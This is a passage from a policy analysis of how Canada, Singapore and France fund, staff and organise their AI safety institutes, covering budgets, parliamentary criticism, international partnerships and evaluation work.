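It's also a little unclear what the money will buy. The department's note lists "transparency evaluations" of AI models, along with tracking new risks and technical research, while Carney's announcement and the law firm Baker McKenzie refer to "transparent evaluations". The first phrase could mean checking how open a developer is about its model, which is a smaller task than publicly testing what the model can do, as the second could mean. Public testing would bring the institute closer to its British counterpart.

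The government's desire for wider AI adoption gave it a practical reason to spend more on safety. Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI, and only 12% of its businesses used the technology, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The government wants to raise that share to 60% by 2034 and, like Champagne when he launched the institute, is relying on trust to increase adoption. This argument has helped the institute so far, but it would be weaker if adoption rose quickly without the institute's help, or if the institute's findings discouraged people from using AI.

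The institute receives at most 2.5% of the strategy's package of more than C$2 billion. The package also includes a promised C$700 million to give smaller companies access to computing power and C$130 million to turn AI research into businesses.

### Too small and too quiet?

Criticism of Solomon in Parliament has focused more on Canada's missing rules and thin resources than on the institute itself. Maxime Blanchette-Joncas, a Bloc Québécois member, told Solomon in February that he wanted the most powerful engine in his car but had no brakes or legal framework. Solomon replied that existing law was "not a void" and that he would soon update the privacy legislation. The update would help with personal data but would not give the institute a right to examine models.

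Senator Burey came closer to the question of size, saying a Senate study had heard that research money for trust and AI literacy was "meagre". Solomon spoke mostly about literacy courses in reply. The additional C$50 million in June answered her concern better than he did. Another senator, Denise Batters, complained that the new ministry seemed to have only a few officials of its own, against about 17 political staff in the minister's office. Solomon replied that the ministry could draw on the whole innovation department.

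In a letter, 160 academics, lawyers and civil society groups criticised the consultation behind the strategy for its short timetable, the priority it gave to business interests and the lack of human rights representatives on the government's task force. A member of the ethics committee read out part of the letter. According to the Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026), Solomon defended the speed and confirmed that officials had used AI to help process more than 11,000 public responses in eight days, a job he said would otherwise have taken eight months.

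The complaint that the Canadian institute is too quiet has some merit. When the institute signed its agreement with Korea AISI in July 2026, Kim spoke for the Korean side and Solomon for the Canadian one. Neither the announcement nor the department's two briefing notes named a head of the Canadian institute, so it is hard to tell whether its leadership has changed since Trudeau left. This also means the public hears about the institute's work largely from a minister who is trying to promote AI, which is awkward if the institute finds something alarming.

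### Partners abroad and a proposed G7 board

Britain is Canada's most important foreign partner in AI safety. The two countries agreed to cooperate in May 2024, and their ministers promised to arrange secondments and share computing resources, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit by Solomon to London. The new version adds regular exchanges about what frontier models can do, joint work on security standards, and the sharing of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

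The renewal is good evidence that both governments still want the Canadian institute to exist, since they named it and recommitted to its cooperation with the British one, but it is weaker evidence of activity. In 2024 the two sides promised measures to make staff exchanges easier. More than two years later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) describes them as still "exploring" such measures. The statement mentions no money. The partnership's title has changed from "safety" to "security", although the Canadian institute has kept its name.

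Solomon has larger ambitions for international work. He raised AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September 2026. On 22 September he said he had spoken that day with his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release, The Canadian Press reported. The next day he was more cautious, saying Canada was "advocating alongside our partners", according to *AI minister says Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety* (Karadeglija, 2026).

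Carney had said the week before that a body along the lines of the Financial Stability Board would make sense. He chaired that board from 2011 to 2018. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to agree on common standards, but it has no legal power over them and does not inspect banks itself. A board that tested AI models before release would have to do considerably more, and would need skilled evaluators and access to unreleased models. Canada's own institute had to rely on a request from its minister just to look at OpenAI's safety protocols.

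## Singapore and France: a role given to existing bodies

Singapore and France gave the role of AI safety institute to existing bodies. Canada, by contrast, created a new office with its own funding, though it pays outside bodies to do the institute's research. In Singapore, a state agency gave a university centre an additional title. In France, the government grouped four existing public bodies, named the group and put two of its own offices in charge.

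A government sets up an institute of this kind by picking bodies that already have relevant skills, announcing their new role and sending their staff to meetings abroad. It needs no founding law, building or recruitment drive, and everyone stays on the same payroll. France's INESIA is the clearest example because it has no legal personality, so it can't employ anyone, sign a contract or hold money in its own name.

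A later government hostile to INESIA would find little to abolish, and dropping the name would save almost nothing. It is easier to save money on organisations that have budgets. The French Sénat's *L’essentiel sur le projet de loi de finances pour 2026* (2025) describes a merger of two strategy and planning bodies, which the government expected to save 12% of their running costs by the end of 2025. The government also planned to cut ten posts from the merged body in 2026. But INESIA could also fade away without anyone deciding to close it, because its members could move people to other work without any published figure falling.

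### A grant older than the institute

Singapore announced its S$50 million in 2021, three years before it had an AI safety institute. Josephine Teo said that year that the country would invest this amount over five years in a trusted digital environment, according to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency. In June 2022 she said that the state agency IMDA and the National Research Foundation would put S$50 million, apparently the same money, into a new Digital Trust Centre.

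The centre worked on trust technology, which includes tools for sharing data without exposing it and for checking digital identities. It also had to train at least 100 people. Three of its four fields were identity, secure computing and the analysis of sensitive data. The fourth, "trusted accreditation", covered ways to test digital products, including whether an AI system is fair. AI evaluation was therefore part of the plan from the start, but probably a small part.

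The five-year grant began on 1 October 2022, and about a third of its term had passed when IMDA designated the centre in May 2024. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* attributes the centre's funding to a national research plan called RIE 2025 and gives no separate sum for AI safety. In November 2026 the Digital Trust Centre still named the 2022 grant as its funding source. The grant averages S$10 million a year, which looks similar to the Canadian institute's C$10 million, but it must also pay for work on cryptography and digital identity, and it is unclear how much reaches AI safety.

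Lam Kwok Yan, who has directed the centre since it opened, writes in a message on the Digital Trust Centre website that the two funders invested the money "over the next five years". Counted from the start of the grant, those years end on 30 September 2027. Neither the centre nor IMDA names a successor grant, but ten months remain and the funders may not have announced their decision yet.

The centre also has joint laboratories with Mastercard and with Ant International, a payments company. The Ant laboratory is a five-year project on privacy technology, including language models that protect the data they process. Partnerships like these could help keep the centre open after 2027. But the companies are interested mainly in privacy and secure payments, so the safety institute would depend more on the state renewing its support.

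### What the Singapore institute does

According to the Singapore AISI, IMDA sets baseline policy and deals with foreign institutes and other government agencies, while the university centre leads the research. They share the technical work. This division gives the institute some protection, because if the grant lapsed, IMDA would keep the foreign partnerships and could give the title to another body. The centre has less protection, because IMDA is its partner, provides part of its funding as one of two funders, and decides what happens to the title.

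When it was designated, the institute took on four research areas: methods for testing AI models; safe practices for designing, developing and deploying them; "content assurance", meaning ways to reduce the risks of AI-generated content; and research to inform governance and policy.

The institute now describes its work differently. Its technical testing concentrates on languages and AI agents, and it also studies how AI affects society, including emotional dependency on AI systems and "cognitive offloading", people's habit of letting a machine do their thinking. These subjects fit loosely within the original areas, so IMDA didn't need to change the mandate. Such a broad mandate gives researchers useful freedom, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the institute has done what the government asked.

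Much of its published work comes from joint tests. With J-AISI, it translated local safety benchmarks into other languages. With the Canadian institute, it examined whether language models grade other models' answers consistently across languages. Evaluators use models as judges because people can't read every answer in a large test. If a judge is more lenient in one language, a model will look safer in that language than it is.

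The Singapore institute worked with Korea AISI to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks. It also used Moonshot, its open-source evaluation tool, to test agents in several languages as part of the international network's joint exercises. It runs workshops and red-teaming challenges for its neighbours in Southeast Asia and the wider region.

Singapore has therefore run tests with three of the other four institutes covered here. That is a respectable record for a university centre that was given the role of safety institute on top of its existing work. But the tests mostly concern how to measure models well across languages, and they do not show that Singapore could examine a powerful new model before its release.

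Singapore's government may not want that capacity. Indiplomacy (2026) reports that Teo told an AI safety conference in 2026 that Singapore did not aim to compete with larger countries on spending or scale, and that safety should not be seen as an obstacle to innovation. She also mentioned a programme to accredit outside companies that test AI. If that market grows, Singapore could leave much routine testing to private firms and keep its institute small.

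### INESIA's members and supervisors

Indiplomacy (2025) reported that Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, announced INESIA on 31 January 2025 and said it would help people use AI "in confidence". In *Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle* (2025), the government called it a first in Europe, which is true only if Britain is not counted as part of Europe.

Two offices steer INESIA. The SGDSN, the general secretariat for defence and national security, works under the prime minister. The DGE is the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise. The four members are:

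- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which belongs to the SGDSN
- Inria, the computer science institute
- LNE, the national metrology and testing laboratory
- PEReN, a unit of digital regulation experts at the economy ministry

The four bodies had worked together before INESIA. Fabien Le Voyer, director of the AI programme at Inria, said his institute had held agreements with the other three for several years and had been working with them on AI evaluation for more than a year. INESIA gave them a common strategy and a way to represent France abroad.

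Le Voyer described a broader task than most AI safety institutes have. INESIA would support the EU's AI Act, so it would examine all the systems the Act regulates, not just the most advanced models. It would supply measurements and test methods for Articles 8 to 15, whose requirements include robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. It would also compare the performance of AI systems and write new benchmarks where necessary, for example in French. For the Paris summit, Inria and its partners were preparing a ranking of language models that included questions from the *baccalauréat*, the French school-leaving exam.

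### A greater emphasis on national security

INESIA presented its work at a scientific day on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch. Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described the institute's publications that day as its first. Inria had mentioned a contribution to a report on AI and cybersecurity in early 2025, so "first" presumably refers to results that INESIA published as its own. The article also said that France is far behind the US and China in building AI models and is trying to gain influence in AI security instead.

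ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four lines of work. In the first, on cybersecurity, researchers measure how much AI models can help in an attack on a computer system. ANSSI describes the second, on AI agents, in the same words, which is probably a copying mistake. In the third, researchers measure how much sensitive biological and chemical knowledge the models share. In the fourth, they study where models stand on the competing narratives of public debate, which matters to a government worried about foreign propaganda.

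The same day, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. They started from the fact that advanced models can analyse source code, reason about mathematics and carry out complex technical tasks. These abilities could help defenders find security flaws quickly, but they could also help attackers. The state plans to use INESIA's work to advise on securing computer systems, including those that run AI agents, and to detect foreign manipulation of information.

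This programme is narrower than the one Le Voyer described in 2025. INESIA still supports the AI Act, but ANSSI mentions this last, and none of the four lines of work concerns the ordinary AI systems that the Act also regulates. But ANSSI is a security agency, so its account of the day may leave out regulatory work by other members.

The change of emphasis came under a new prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, and a new digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, but there is little sign that either ordered it. The two supervisors and four members are the same as at the launch, and in February 2025 LNE was already describing national security and public trust as INESIA's two purposes.

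Events probably had more influence. At a press conference on 19 November 2026, Lecornu spoke of a large theft of data from the tax authority that summer and a recent attack on refrigeration facilities, which French services attributed to Iran. He said AI was helping attackers work faster and on a larger scale, according to the transcript in info.gouv.fr's *Cybersécurité : l’État renforce la protection des Français* (2026). A prime minister of any party with these worries has a use for people who can measure what AI adds to a cyberattack.

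For 2027, INESIA plans to improve its evaluation methods and develop French expertise in attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. It also wants to follow up on the diagnosis of AI incidents and work more closely with evaluators in France and abroad. ANSSI's summary gives no staff numbers or funding for these plans.

### No budget line of its own

INESIA's costs are hard to find because its members get their money through different parts of the state. The most obvious place to look is the budget for the prime minister's services, which pays for the SGDSN and ANSSI. The Sénat summary divides the main programme in that budget, worth about €918 million in 2026, into nine lines, none of which is for INESIA.

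The senators mention INESIA once, as one of several promising initiatives, and give no funding figure for it. The mention comes under a heading that criticises the low level of planned AI investment and a "lack of ambition". Their criticism was mainly about the directorate that runs the state's own digital services rather than INESIA, but it does suggest that AI had not been a spending priority.

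The 2026 budget bill gave the SGDSN 18 more posts and €25 million more to spend. Masset (2025), in *Direction de l’action du Gouvernement*, the full Senate opinion, links the increase to cybersecurity and foreign interference. Viginum, the service that watches for foreign interference online, was to get three more posts, and ANSSI had new duties under EU rules on network security and the security of digital products. Some of the new staff may spend time on INESIA's work, but the opinion does not connect the posts to it.

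Without its own budget line, INESIA is harder for a senator to defend than the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL told Masset that it needed 15 more posts in 2026 for its work on the AI Act and related rules, and that the government had given it none. He proposed adding ten. The CNIL had a published budget and staff total, so a senator could see the shortage and argue for a remedy. INESIA's members can ask for more people for themselves, but a senator would have no figure for INESIA itself to start from.

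The funding most likely to serve INESIA's purpose is for a €13.5 million research programme that Inria launched in September 2026. The programme will study how to evaluate the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems, with support from the France 2030 investment plan, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). LaLIST does not mention INESIA, but Le Voyer said in 2025 that one of INESIA's missions was to consolidate a research programme led by Inria, and this looks very much like that programme. Even so, the money belongs to an Inria programme, which could continue if INESIA disappeared.

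In November 2026 Lecornu said the government was requiring ministries to set aside money in the 2027 budget solely for cybersecurity, because for years they had been more tempted to spend on new applications than on protection. He was talking about the state's own computer systems, so this isn't evidence of funding for testing AI models. INESIA's share of any increase in 2027 is unknown.

### A label or a real capacity?

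A government that only renames existing work may not have created an institute at all. It gets a seat in the international network, while the same people do much the same work with the same money. Some evidence from both countries supports this criticism. Singapore announced no new funding with the designation. In France, the members were already cooperating, and ANSSI, Inria and PEReN could probably have written their cybersecurity report without INESIA.

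These existing bodies already had skills that a new institute would need years to build. LNE has worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Many of these systems must have been much simpler than today's frontier models, but experience in designing fair, repeatable tests is still relevant. ANSSI knows how real attackers work, which helps it judge whether an AI model would be useful to them. Japan instead set up a new secretariat, J-AISI, which after two years still lacked the resources to carry out evaluations itself.

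I find this reply convincing about skills but not about staff time.

ANSSI's staff also have to enforce the new EU rules, and a large cyberattack would quickly take them away from research on AI models. The two supervisors can limit this problem, because ANSSI belongs to one of them and PEReN sits in the same ministry as the other. They have less control over Inria and LNE, which have their own programmes and clients.

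Singapore has a simpler chain of command, with one agency and one centre, but its grant runs out sooner. A new grant with a stated sum for AI safety would give the institute its own money for the first time. If IMDA instead renews the general grant for trust technology, safety work will still compete with privacy and digital identity for about S$10 million a year.
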